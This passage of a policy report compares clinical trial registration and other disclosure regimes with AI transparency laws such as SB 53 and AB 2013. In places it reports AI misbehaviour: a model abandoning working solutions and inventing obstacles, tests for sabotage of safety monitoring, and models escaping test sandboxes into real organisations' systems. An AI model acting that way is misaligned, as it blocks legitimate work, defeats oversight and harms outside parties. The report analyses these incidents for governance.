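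They still do not rule out self-interest. Google presented its mistake as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning, which makes its usual policy look wise. In the same document, it reported that the model had not sabotaged safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. OpenAI's staff had already seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, so the story might have leaked. A company under investigation also has reason to look candid. Both companies compete for safety researchers, many of whom want to publish their work.

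Publishing an awkward research finding probably cost companies less than postponing a launch would have. Few customers buy Astra to do safety research, but a company that releases a model three weeks late loses three weeks of sales to competitors. This may be why companies that would not delay a release to finish a report were later willing to publish such a finding.

Outsiders also can't know how typical these two reports are. They can see when a company releases a model without a card, but if it decides not to write up a failed training run, they don't know there was anything to report.

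## How clinical trial registration and other disclosure rules became mandatory

Doctors once had no way of knowing that a drug trial had gone unreported, much as outsiders cannot know about an AI company's unpublished failures. To solve this, medical researchers began to register each trial publicly before they knew the result, so that people would notice if the result never appeared. Registration went from voluntary to an enforceable duty over about twenty years, and researchers measured the effects during that time.

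### Trials that doctors never heard about

In 1980 British doctors gave lorcainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, to patients who had just had a heart attack. Nine of the 48 patients who took it died, compared with one of the 47 who took a placebo. The doctors put the deaths down to chance. The manufacturer then dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the doctors did not publish the trial until 1993. By then a large American trial had shown that similar drugs killed patients.

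In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials that companies had submitted to the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with what journals had published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those had been published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were unpublished, 11 had been published in a form that made them look positive, and only 3 had been published as failures. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 94 percent had succeeded, while the FDA, which had all the results, counted 51 percent as positive.

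Companies were only partly to blame for hidden trial results. *Clinical Trial Registration* (DeAngelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2004), a joint statement by the editors of leading medical journals, admitted that researchers and editors were less excited by trials in which a new treatment failed. It added that results that threatened someone's financial interests were especially likely to stay hidden.

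### A weak law and a lawsuit

In 1997, Congress passed a law that required a public registry of clinical trials. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, launched it as ClinicalTrials.gov in February 2000 (Zarin, Bergeris and colleagues, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, 2005). The law required registration only for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions. Public Citizen's *A Policy Study of Clinical Trial Registries and Results Databases* notes that the site listed trials but not their results.

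The 1997 law also had no penalty for companies that ignored it, and *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) describes compliance with such laws as incomplete. Some companies registered a trial but entered "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. The registry's staff could do little about this because the law did not specify how informative an entry had to be.

In June 2004 New York Attorney General Eliot Spitzer sued GlaxoSmithKline over its antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil. He accused the company of "repeated and persistent fraud" for concealing what it knew about the drug's safety and effectiveness in children and adolescents. According to the complaint, the company had run at least five studies in young people and published only one. Spitzer sued under general fraud law rather than the registration law, much as California later used older laws to sue OpenAI.

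GlaxoSmithKline settled for $2.5 million, about three hours of its 2002 earnings. It also agreed to post summaries of its trial results online, which turned out to matter more than the money. In 2007, researchers used the company's database to show that its diabetes drug Avandia increased the risk of heart attacks.

### The journals refuse unregistered trials

In September 2004 editors from eleven medical journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that they would no longer consider unregistered trials for publication. Researchers had to register any trial that began after July 1, 2005, before enrolling patients. They had until September 13, 2005, to register trials already under way. The rule covered trials comparing the effects of treatments on health, but not early studies of a drug's toxicity.

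The editors had no legal authority, but they controlled publication in leading journals, which helps companies persuade doctors to prescribe their drugs and helps academics get promoted. It also mattered that the editors acted together, because a researcher turned away by one journal could otherwise have gone to another.

Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, compared the registry before and after the deadline.

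| | May 20, 2005 | October 11, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All registered studies | 13,153 | 22,714 |
| Organisations registering studies | 667 | 1,969 |
| Treatment trials registered by companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Treatment trials registered by universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |

New registrations surged in the weeks around September 13, and the timing makes it hard to attribute the surge to anything but the journals. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* shows that registrations in Japan's registry peaked in the same month, then fell to fewer than 40 a month for about two and a half years. Some of the surge was therefore a backlog of older trials. In the United States, though, total registrations passed 40,000 by 2007.

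Companies also registered trials that the law didn't require them to register. The law covered only trials conducted under a special FDA permit for testing drugs. Trials without this permit made up 4 percent of the companies' registered trials in May 2005, but 45 percent of those they added by October.

Public outrage probably made it easier for the editors to act. Deborah Zarin, who ran the registry, said in *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies* that experts had long wanted registries, but the public had not grasped their importance until the outcry over Paxil and the painkiller Vioxx. But she said the "avalanche" of registrations began with the editors' announcement.

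The drug industry had at first resisted registration, fearing it would be a burden and stifle competition, according to Bhatt's *Registration of clinical trials* (2008). AI companies now make similar objections. The editors answered that greater public confidence would make up for these drawbacks. They also argued that patients who volunteer for a trial take risks to help others and deserve to have the result known.

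### Why the details of the form mattered

Before the deadline, the editors warned in *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) that they would reject registrations with missing or uninformative entries. They adopted a list of 20 items from the World Health Organization (WHO), including the treatment, the number of patients and the primary outcome, the main result a trial is designed to measure.

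In May, 120 of Merck's 132 registered trials lacked a specific drug name. By October, only one of its 184 trials did. GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer improved less, and 21 percent of GlaxoSmithKline's entries were still uninformative.

The registry itself did not require companies to fill in the primary outcome, and they left it blank in 24 percent of the trials they registered between May and October. Pfizer completed the field for 221 of 224 trials, while Novartis, a similar company using the same form, did so for 8 of 239. Zarin and colleagues concluded that registering a trial is not a good indicator of whether a company follows the policy. The number of system cards AI companies publish is a similarly poor indicator of whether they follow disclosure policies.

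### The duty to report results

Registration showed that a trial existed, but not how it turned out. In September 2007 Congress extended registration to most drug and device trials beyond the earliest phase. It also required researchers to post results for many of these trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. The FDA could fine researchers who didn't comply up to $10,000 a day, and the NIH could withhold grants.

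The US health department issued the detailed rule in September 2016, nine years after Congress passed the law, and it took effect on January 18, 2017. The rule specified which trials the law covered and extended the reporting duty to products that the FDA had not approved. The first results under the rule were due in January 2018.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Only 41 percent had reported within the one-year deadline, and 36 percent had not reported at all. The median trial took 424 days, about two months past the deadline, so many were not very late. But compliance had not improved since July 2018.

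Companies were more likely than universities to report on time, and organisations that ran many trials did much better than those that ran few. Large companies may have more reason than universities to conceal a failed drug, but they have staff whose job is to file reports, while university researchers gain little from reporting a failure.

Two studies of universities support this explanation. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had published articles on 69 percent of them but posted results in the registry for only 46 percent. The law did not cover every trial, but the gap is consistent with a profession that rewards articles more than registry entries.

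The other study, *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found 1,468 trials without results on the American registry in October 2020. The researchers counted only four of these as subject to the US reporting law. The WHO had called for all trial results to be public since 2015, but most of the universities had not followed this standard when they weren't required to.

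### Many reminders and no fines

The FDA has hardly used its powers. It sent 232 preliminary notices from 2013 to April 2026, and eight formal notices of noncompliance from 2021 to April 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. A copy of the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement table lists no penalties against the eight recipients of formal notices. In October the FDA sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

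The group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines had petitioned the FDA to impose fines and publish its preliminary notices. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish the notices but would not commit to fines, citing its discretion over enforcement.

On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers that appeared not to have submitted required results for over 3,000 trials. The agency estimated that 29.6 percent of the trials that the law very probably covers had no results in the registry.

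The campaign group TranspariMED had suggested such messages and expects them to bring in hundreds of missing results. It blames the poor record partly on the law, under which officials have to examine each trial's files to establish whether the duty applies. In TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, Christopher Morten, a law professor who led the petition, worried that the messages might be "more symbolic than substantive", and Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted the FDA to start imposing fines.

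Reporting has probably improved. TranspariMED cites an independent tracker that puts the share of missing results at 21.5 percent, compared with 36 percent in the study by DeVito and colleagues. The two figures may use different methods, and researchers have had more time to report older trials. Still, most researchers now post results, even though nobody has ever been fined under the law. The threat of a fine may be enough for organisations with lawyers, and public trackers add some pressure. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* ranks sponsors by name. The institute began doing this because the FDA did not publicly track compliance.

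European regulators have also relied on reminders and publicity. In May 2026 campaigners publicised a study that found half of all medicine trials in Europe were breaching a new transparency law. The European Medicines Agency now publishes the share of overdue results every quarter and sends automatic reminders. Bruckner (2026) reports in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* that the agency's latest figure for missing results is below 10 percent. A trial can also break the law by reporting late or leaving out required information, so this figure does not show that most of the breaches have ended. Bruckner notes that regulators do not seem to check whether the uploaded documents are complete.

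### Did registration make results more honest?

A heart drug trial may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and a dozen other outcomes. Registration should make it harder for researchers to wait until they have seen the data and then choose whichever measure makes the drug look best as the main result.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

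Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been able to choose their main result afterwards, about half of these trials could have looked successful, much like the earlier ones.

The study suggests that registration may have caused the change but cannot prove it. Every trial after 2000 was registered and none before it was, so other changes around that time could explain the data equally well. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new drug to add a benefit. The institute had also become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin found no sign that a switch from placebos to tougher comparisons explained the decline, but they accept that they cannot establish the cause.

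The dates of the trials raise another doubt. Eighteen of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in February 2000. Researchers therefore probably registered most of the 25 trials partway through. Registration could still have stopped them from swapping outcomes at the end, but it cannot have shaped how they designed those trials.

Studies of switched outcomes test the mechanism more directly by comparing a trial's registered outcome with the published one. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) examined 323 trials in ten leading journals. Four years after the editors' announcement, 28 percent of these trials had no registration, and only 147 had an adequate one. The registered and published outcomes differed in 31 percent of those 147. They could judge the effect of the switch in 23 cases, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant result.

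In a later project called COMPare, Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five top journals. In 58 of them, researchers had left out or added outcomes without saying so. The team wrote to the journals about each one, and the editors published 23 of the letters. A registry helps people catch a switched outcome only if somebody compares the registry entry with the published paper, and the journals that had demanded registration were often not doing this. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, had already argued for routine audits and for holding individuals accountable.

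### Company accounts

US financial disclosure also began with a private gatekeeper, the New York Stock Exchange. In 1866 the exchange asked a railroad for financial information, and the railroad replied that it made no reports and published no statements. Around 1900 the exchange began to require companies that wanted a listing to publish annual accounts. But until 1910 it also ran a separate department for unlisted stocks, where people could trade shares of companies that disclosed little. An exchange earns money from trading, so it loses revenue when it turns companies away.

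After the crash of 1929, Congress passed laws in 1933 and 1934 that required companies to make financial disclosures, and created the Securities and Exchange Commission to enforce them. The economist George Benston argued in 1973 that this had achieved little. He found that 62 percent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange had already disclosed their sales before the 1934 law, and that the new requirement had no clear effect on the share prices of the rest.

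Better evidence for mandatory disclosure comes from 1964, when Congress extended the requirement to large companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) found that shares of the most affected companies gained between 11.5 and 22.1 percent relative to similar companies from the time the law was proposed until it took effect. Investors apparently expected disclosure to make managers serve them better. They could sell their shares if they disliked what the accounts showed, which gave companies a reason to care about the contents.

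Some companies have switched markets rather than disclose. In 1999 an American market for small stocks began to require the same filings, and Bushee and Leuz (2005) found that about three quarters of the companies that had not been filing moved to a market with no such rule.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. The next summer a leak at the company's plant in West Virginia sent more than a hundred people to hospital. In 1986 Congress required US factories to report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they had released into the air, water and land. The government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory.

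Because every factory reported in the same units, journalists could immediately rank the worst polluters. Hamilton (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in 1989. Reported releases of the originally listed chemicals fell by nearly half over the following decade.

The real fall may have been smaller. The law lets factories estimate their releases without installing monitors. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match the measurements. They also checked the first digits of the reported figures, because in many natural sets of numbers 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common. The monitor readings followed this pattern, but the factories' figures for lead and nitric acid did not, so some of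 those figures were probably inaccurate.

Comparable numbers thus created pressure to improve, but also a reason to report improvement that had not happened. A common score for AI safety would have the same problem unless outsiders could repeat the test.

### EU sustainability reporting

Lawmakers can also narrow a disclosure mandate. In 2022 the EU adopted a directive that would have required about 50,000 companies to report on their effects on the climate, workers and communities. The first standards contained more than 1,000 possible data points. The largest companies published their first reports in 2025.

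By then European governments were more worried about competitiveness. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting about 80 percent of the companies covered by the directive, and that April the EU gave most companies that had not yet started reporting two more years to begin. The final deal, reached in December 2025, limits the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. The body that drafts the standards also proposed cutting the number of compulsory data points by 61 percent.

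Most of these companies had never filed a report, so few investors or campaigners relied on one, but the companies already knew the costs. With trial registration, by contrast, tens of thousands of trials were in the registry before Congress made reporting results mandatory. This may have made the trial law harder to attack, though drug companies also had less to fear from it because the FDA barely enforced it.

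AI disclosure laws are less open to the complaint that they burden small firms, because they put their heaviest duties on a few very large developers. But those developers have plenty of money for lobbying.

### Which conditions exist for AI

Four conditions made a difference in these cases, though the evidence for penalties is weaker than for the others.

| Condition | Evidence from other fields | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
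|---|---|---|
| A gatekeeper that can refuse something companies need | Trial registrations rose 73 percent in five months around the journals' deadline | No private body with similar power |
| A standard format | Uninformative entries fell once editors threatened to reject them; factories report in the same units | An EU template for training data, but no common public format for risk tests |
| A public register that exposes absence | Anyone can count overdue trial results | Lists of developers in New York from 2027 and Illinois later, but no register of tests |
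| Penalties that officials use | Unclear, since most trials report although the FDA has never fined anyone | Fines available in the EU and California, with none known so far |

A journal has acted as a gatekeeper for AI once, when reviewers for *Nature* got DeepSeek to add details about safety to its paper on R1. But OpenAI does not need a journal to sell GPT-6 Astra. The big cloud companies are better placed to require disclosure, because many businesses use AI models through them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could refuse to offer any model without a system card. But they also develop models and earn money from hosting other companies' models, so they have the same reason to be lenient as the stock exchange had with its unlisted stocks. Large customers and insurers have less of a conflict of interest, but they would have to agree on what to demand.

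The lack of a register of tests is probably the most serious gap. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but neither that list nor the states' lists of developers will show that a company ran a test and left out the result. Outsiders could spot such omissions if companies had to announce their main safety tests before running them, but no AI law requires them to do this publicly.

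The FDA's record on penalties suggests that regulators can get most organisations to comply by sending reminders and publishing compliance rates, but will struggle to reach the rest. When a fifth to a third of trials go unreported, a lot of evidence is missing. There are so few frontier AI developers that one refusing to report could matter more than hundreds of unreported small trials.

### Where the comparison fails

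A clinical trial is hard to hide completely because an ethics committee approves it, hospitals recruit for it, and patients know they took part. An AI developer can run a safety test a thousand times overnight on slightly different versions of a model without anyone outside the company knowing. Registering every run would produce too many entries for readers to follow, so a register would have to be limited to the tests a company uses to decide whether to release a model.

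Drug companies must also convince the FDA that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it, so public trial results add to an existing check. In the United States no agency has to approve an AI model before its release, so outsiders rely more on what the developer publishes. Publishing the results of a failed antidepressant trial also raises none of the security concerns that justify withholding some AI test results.

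The ethical argument applies only partly to AI. The journal editors based the duty to disclose on a debt to volunteers who had taken risks so that others could learn. Most people whom an AI model might harm never volunteered to take a risk. They have a strong claim to protection, but the argument that they are owed every test result is less direct.

The thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks are something like a registered primary outcome. A company that redefines a threshold after testing a model is doing much the same as a researcher who switches outcomes. Readers can more easily find out about the switch in a clinical trial, because ClinicalTrials.gov keeps dated earlier versions of every entry, which show when researchers changed their primary outcome. No law requires AI companies to keep the old versions of their frameworks online.

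## Whether disclosure informs oversight or only looks as if it does

Publishing trial results helps patients only if doctors read them and prescribe differently. Most disclosure laws depend on a chain of this kind, which Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, call an action cycle. It has six steps:

1. A government creates a duty to disclose.
2. Companies publish new information.
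3. People notice the information and understand it.
4. They act differently, for example by buying from someone else.
5. The companies notice.
6. The companies change what they do.

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades show the cycle working. Since 1997, restaurants there have had to display the hygiene inspector's grade of A, B or C in the window. Early research found that A-grade restaurants earned more and C-grade restaurants less. Kitchens became cleaner, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. The grades worked because customers saw them while choosing where to eat.

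Attempts to make US hospitals disclose medical errors did much worse than restaurant hygiene disclosure. Most patients ignored the published report cards and followed the advice of their doctors and families. The errors were also hard to police, because they usually happened with few people present. Misbehavior by an AI model inside its developer's systems is more like a hospital error than a dirty restaurant kitchen, because few people are in a position to see it.

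Fung and colleagues distinguish between having effects and being effective. If shoppers use food labels to pick biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have had an effect but have not been effective, because Congress wanted to reduce heart disease. Fung, Graham and Weil later examined eighteen disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for.

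### One AI disclosure from start to finish

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. According to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026), the company said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in "every major operating system and every major web browser". Anthropic had already briefed senior federal officials privately, though no state disclosure law required it to.

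The officials understood the warning well enough to act on it the same day. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to a meeting in Washington. They described no specific threat but encouraged the banks to run the model against their own systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Within a week, Goldman Sachs's chief executive told analysts that the bank was "supplementing" its cyber defences, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Is Using Mythos, Working With Anthropic on Cyber Risks* (2026).

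Regulators elsewhere followed. In July the European Central Bank wrote to 110 banks, according to MPA's *Lenders given stark AI warning by regulators*. It set an October 31 deadline for plans to deal with models like Mythos, relying on an existing EU law on banks' digital resilience, as Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) explains. The Australian financial regulator, APRA, also named Mythos in a letter to the companies it supervises, but the letter reported on a review from the previous year, so APRA would probably have warned them about AI anyway.

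These steps went quickly because bank supervisors already had staff, powers and procedures for cyber risk. The last part of the cycle is less clear. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, reported that the Federal Reserve's vice chair, Michelle Bowman, said banks of all sizes were worried about getting access to Mythos. If Anthropic met that demand, it would share the model more widely, which is different from making it safer.

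Anthropic made its most important change, restricting the release, before it published anything. Companies often act early because they expect publicity. Fung and colleagues describe how American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first pollution figures were made public. But Anthropic attributed its decision to the results of its own tests, so the prospect of publicity may have had little to do with it.

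The disclosure therefore changed decisions at banks and regulators, but nobody has shown that the banks are now harder to hack. The public announcement's contribution is also hard to judge, because officials had the private briefings and some companies could soon test the model themselves. The Washington meeting left no written record. In *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in Notice & Comment, Ovais Rehman Shah argues that without one, the banks cannot verify the grounds for the warning or show later what it required of them. He proposes giving a confidential written summary to every bank that attends such a meeting.

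### The case against relying on disclosure

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, question the assumption that people who can see a system can control it. Publicity changes the behaviour only of those who are vulnerable to it. If a company's practices become widely known and it doesn't change them, people may become more cynical. Data brokers, who trade in personal information, have so far withstood calls for openness.

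Seeing a system is different from understanding it. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, the engineers had full access to the system and still could not say exactly where the problem was. Ananny and Crawford would rather examine how people, institutions and software work together than look inside one component. The attack on Hugging Face supports this view because it depended on a leaky test environment, disabled filters and poor monitoring as well as on the models. A system card describing only the models would have missed much of the cause.

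Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, concluded more broadly that disclosure rules generally fail. Such rules work only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it properly, and readers find, understand and use it, and these rarely all happen together. They found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois and reviewed the research on whether such rules work, including rules on loans, consent to surgery and the small print of contracts. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

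Part of the harm, in their view, is that disclosure drives out better regulation. California's disclosure law has not ended the argument for stronger powers, although its adoption a year after the governor vetoed direct limits on dangerous models might seem to be an example of this harm. In October 2026 Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky models*).

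The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many cases where disclosure seems to work. Their argument is also mainly about inexperienced people facing an unfamiliar choice, such as a patient deciding on surgery. Someone choosing a chatbot fits that description fairly well, but a bank's security team or an official at the EU's AI Office does not.

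### Three fallacies about training data

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this scepticism to training data laws. They do not oppose openness, and two of them, Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, also work on the Stanford transparency index. They identify three fallacies, each of which involves overlooking a gap.

The specification gap is the difference between what a rule is meant to achieve and the information it demands. To protect their work, writers would need to find out whether a particular book is in a model's training data, but Shen and colleagues found no law that requires companies to tell them. California's AB 2013 makes companies state whether their data includes copyrighted material, but for a large model the answer is almost certainly yes. Checking whether the data represents the whole population would take a large random sample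 of it, which the law doesn't provide either. Even a sample would not show whether the model is biased, because developers can give some examples more weight than others during training.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. AI policy often borrows the idea of a nutrition label, but in 1994 the FDA found that labels on 48 percent of the foods it sampled misstated the vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

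Claims about training data are harder to check than claims about what is in a vitamin, because a model's answers are unreliable evidence of what it was trained on. A model can memorise a text without repeating it, and it can complete a passage word for word even if the passage was not in its training data. AB 2013 puts no agency in charge of checking. Companies also have a reason to be vague, since a frank summary could help someone sue them for copyright infringement, and a lawsuit may cost them far more than a penalty for saying too little.

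The impact gap is the difference between publishing information and changing anyone's behaviour. A customer who objects to training on copyrighted books may have no alternative if every good model was trained on most of the internet. Companies can also comply with a disclosure rule while revealing little. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more labels listed it, because a company is less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little.

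Google's statement under AB 2013 resembles the sesame labels. One short text covers its generative AI products from advertising to YouTube, and it warns that datasets may include copyrighted material and that some include personal information. The statement is probably accurate, but it does not help anyone choose between products. Of the summaries that Shen and colleagues discuss, Anthropic's is the most detailed and gives some information on how the company acquired and processed its data. Shen and colleagues judged that none of the summaries was specific enough to protect creators or improve practice.

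One recommendation is to write disclosures for journalists, researchers and nonprofits, who can explain them to everyone else. This answers part of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection, because most people would not have to read the disclosures themselves. It does not help if the disclosures contain no useful information.

### Whether readers can check a system card

Safety tests have a similar problem, because a score means little without the method. Scores can vary significantly with the wording of the prompts, so *EvalCards* (2025) recommends publishing the prompting method with each score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) criticises reports that describe a model as scoring "above human average" without saying which humans, since a model that beats virologists on a virology test is much more alarming than one that beats undergraduates. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang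 and colleagues, 2025) adds that without the method, readers cannot tell whether a test measures what its developer claims.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra avoids some of these faults. It specifies the level of expert used in its virology comparison, and it discloses that OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers on one biology test. Readers can decide whether that scoring was reasonable, but they cannot repeat the tests that OpenAI keeps private.

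More complete forms would help readers find these details, but they would not improve a poor test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that brings published test results together in one format, warns of "safetywashing". A developer might present a high completeness score as proof of rigorous testing, when it shows only that the documentation is complete. The format also does not establish whether a result is good enough for the model to be safe to use.

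### What defenders of disclosure can point to

A written promise lets outsiders check whether a company has kept it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, alongside its older Preparedness Framework. The company promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project then found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times.

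OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. This reply does not explain the missing tiers, and according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. The accusation was possible only because the law made OpenAI write down its rules, but no penalty or correction is publicly known to have followed.

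Disclosure can also lead others to find errors. After OpenAI revealed in July that its models had broken out of a test, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that three Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, with the earliest case in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing and might never have found out without OpenAI's disclosure.

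The same incidents prompted an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC announced it on September 30, a day after the White House accord on self-regulation (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards and marketing (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). It also plans to make top executives testify. The FTC evidently took the public accounts seriously, but the length of its demands suggests that those accounts left a good deal out.

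Lawmakers have also used disclosures as evidence. In SB 53, California's legislature copied companies' voluntary practice of publishing safety frameworks, although the resulting law was itself largely a disclosure law.

There is less evidence that writing a report improves a company's own practice, though completing the G7 questionnaire could help companies put their policies in order. Outside AI, food companies introduced healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory. A company preparing a risk report might likewise discover that nobody has run an important test, but the public would rarely hear about it.

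### Which decisions changed

The table compares these cases by what people did as a result.

| Disclosure | Who acted | What they did | Did a disclosure law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos's hacking abilities | Financial regulators and banks | Issued warnings, requested plans and strengthened defences | Not the private briefings |
| OpenAI's escaped models | Anthropic | Searched its own records and contacted victims | Apparently not |
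| Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic | The FTC | Demanded documents | Apparently not |
| OpenAI's governance framework | The Midas Project | Accused OpenAI publicly, with no known result | Yes |
| Training-data summaries | Nobody known | Nothing known | Yes |

The disclosures that changed decisions described a particular danger or event and reached organisations with the staff and the motive to respond. The documents that the law required companies to produce have had much less visible influence. This supports the sceptics' view of mandates, though not Ben-Shahar's claim that disclosure does not work at all.

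The comparison is somewhat unfair to the routine documents, because dramatic warnings make the news and a hospital that rejects a model after reading its system card probably tells nobody. The laws are also new. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the training-data summaries date from around the start of 2026. Clear examples involving insurers or courts are hard to find. California's suit against OpenAI relies on the company's public assurances, but the court has not yet decided whether those assurances were misleading.

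Mandates can also change what companies do before anyone reads the documents. Several Chinese companies, for example, stopped letting users create companion chatbots ahead of a filing deadline. This shows more clearly that the mandate had an effect than that it was effective in Fung and colleagues' sense, because whether it made people safer depends on which chatbots disappeared.

### What outside checks add and what they cost

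An outside check can correct a company's account as well as confirm it. The UK AI Security Institute's findings about Astra were much less favourable than OpenAI's own test results, so readers who had seen only OpenAI's results would have thought better of the model.

Checks on training data are less advanced. Shen and colleagues describe several techniques that still need research. A website owner can plant a unique string of text, called a canary. If a model later reproduces it, the owner has strong evidence that the developer trained on the site. A developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of its dataset before training and later prove mathematically that it used only that data, without revealing the data. But developers may be able to filter out canaries, and changing even a few words changes the fingerprint, so it cannot show that a company trained on a lightly edited copy of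 a book.

Checks on unreleased models require access, and every additional person with access is a security risk. The checks also take time, which companies competing to release models are reluctant to give. Apollo Research had only three days with Astra, and OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood Research could examine after the summer's attack. An evaluator may hesitate to complain about such terms because it will need the company's permission again for the next model.

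Evaluators should therefore disclose their working conditions too. Staufer and colleagues' audit cards, as McCaslin and colleagues summarise them, would cover an evaluator's computing resources, its access to data and any independent review of its work. Readers could then distinguish a clean result after three months of full access from one after a few days.

Legal investigations may also make companies less willing to let in outside evaluators. The FTC plans to send demands to third-party AI organisations as well. If these include evaluators, companies may worry that the evaluators' findings will end up in a lawsuit. A law that required access, as the EU's does for its own regulator, would leave companies less choice.

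### How to recognise a box-ticking document

The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute uses "transparency-washing" for something close to transparency theater, and argues that the illusion of change can benefit large technology companies. Outsiders can rarely prove what a company intended, but they can compare the documents.

| What to look at | Box-ticking document | Useful document |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | So broad that they could hardly be false | Specific enough for someone to prove them wrong |
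| Test results | A score on its own | The score, the method and the group it is compared with |
| Bad news | None, or only in general terms | Findings the company would have preferred to avoid |
| Timing | After customers have started using the model | Before they have to decide |
| Different products | The same text for all of them | Differences that reflect each product's risks |

A document can do well on all five points and still not inform oversight if nobody with the power to act on it reads it. But a lack of reaction does not show that a report was useless, because the company may have fixed a problem while preparing the report to avoid having to disclose it. Companies could make such fixes visible by reporting which safety tests a model failed during development and what they changed before release.
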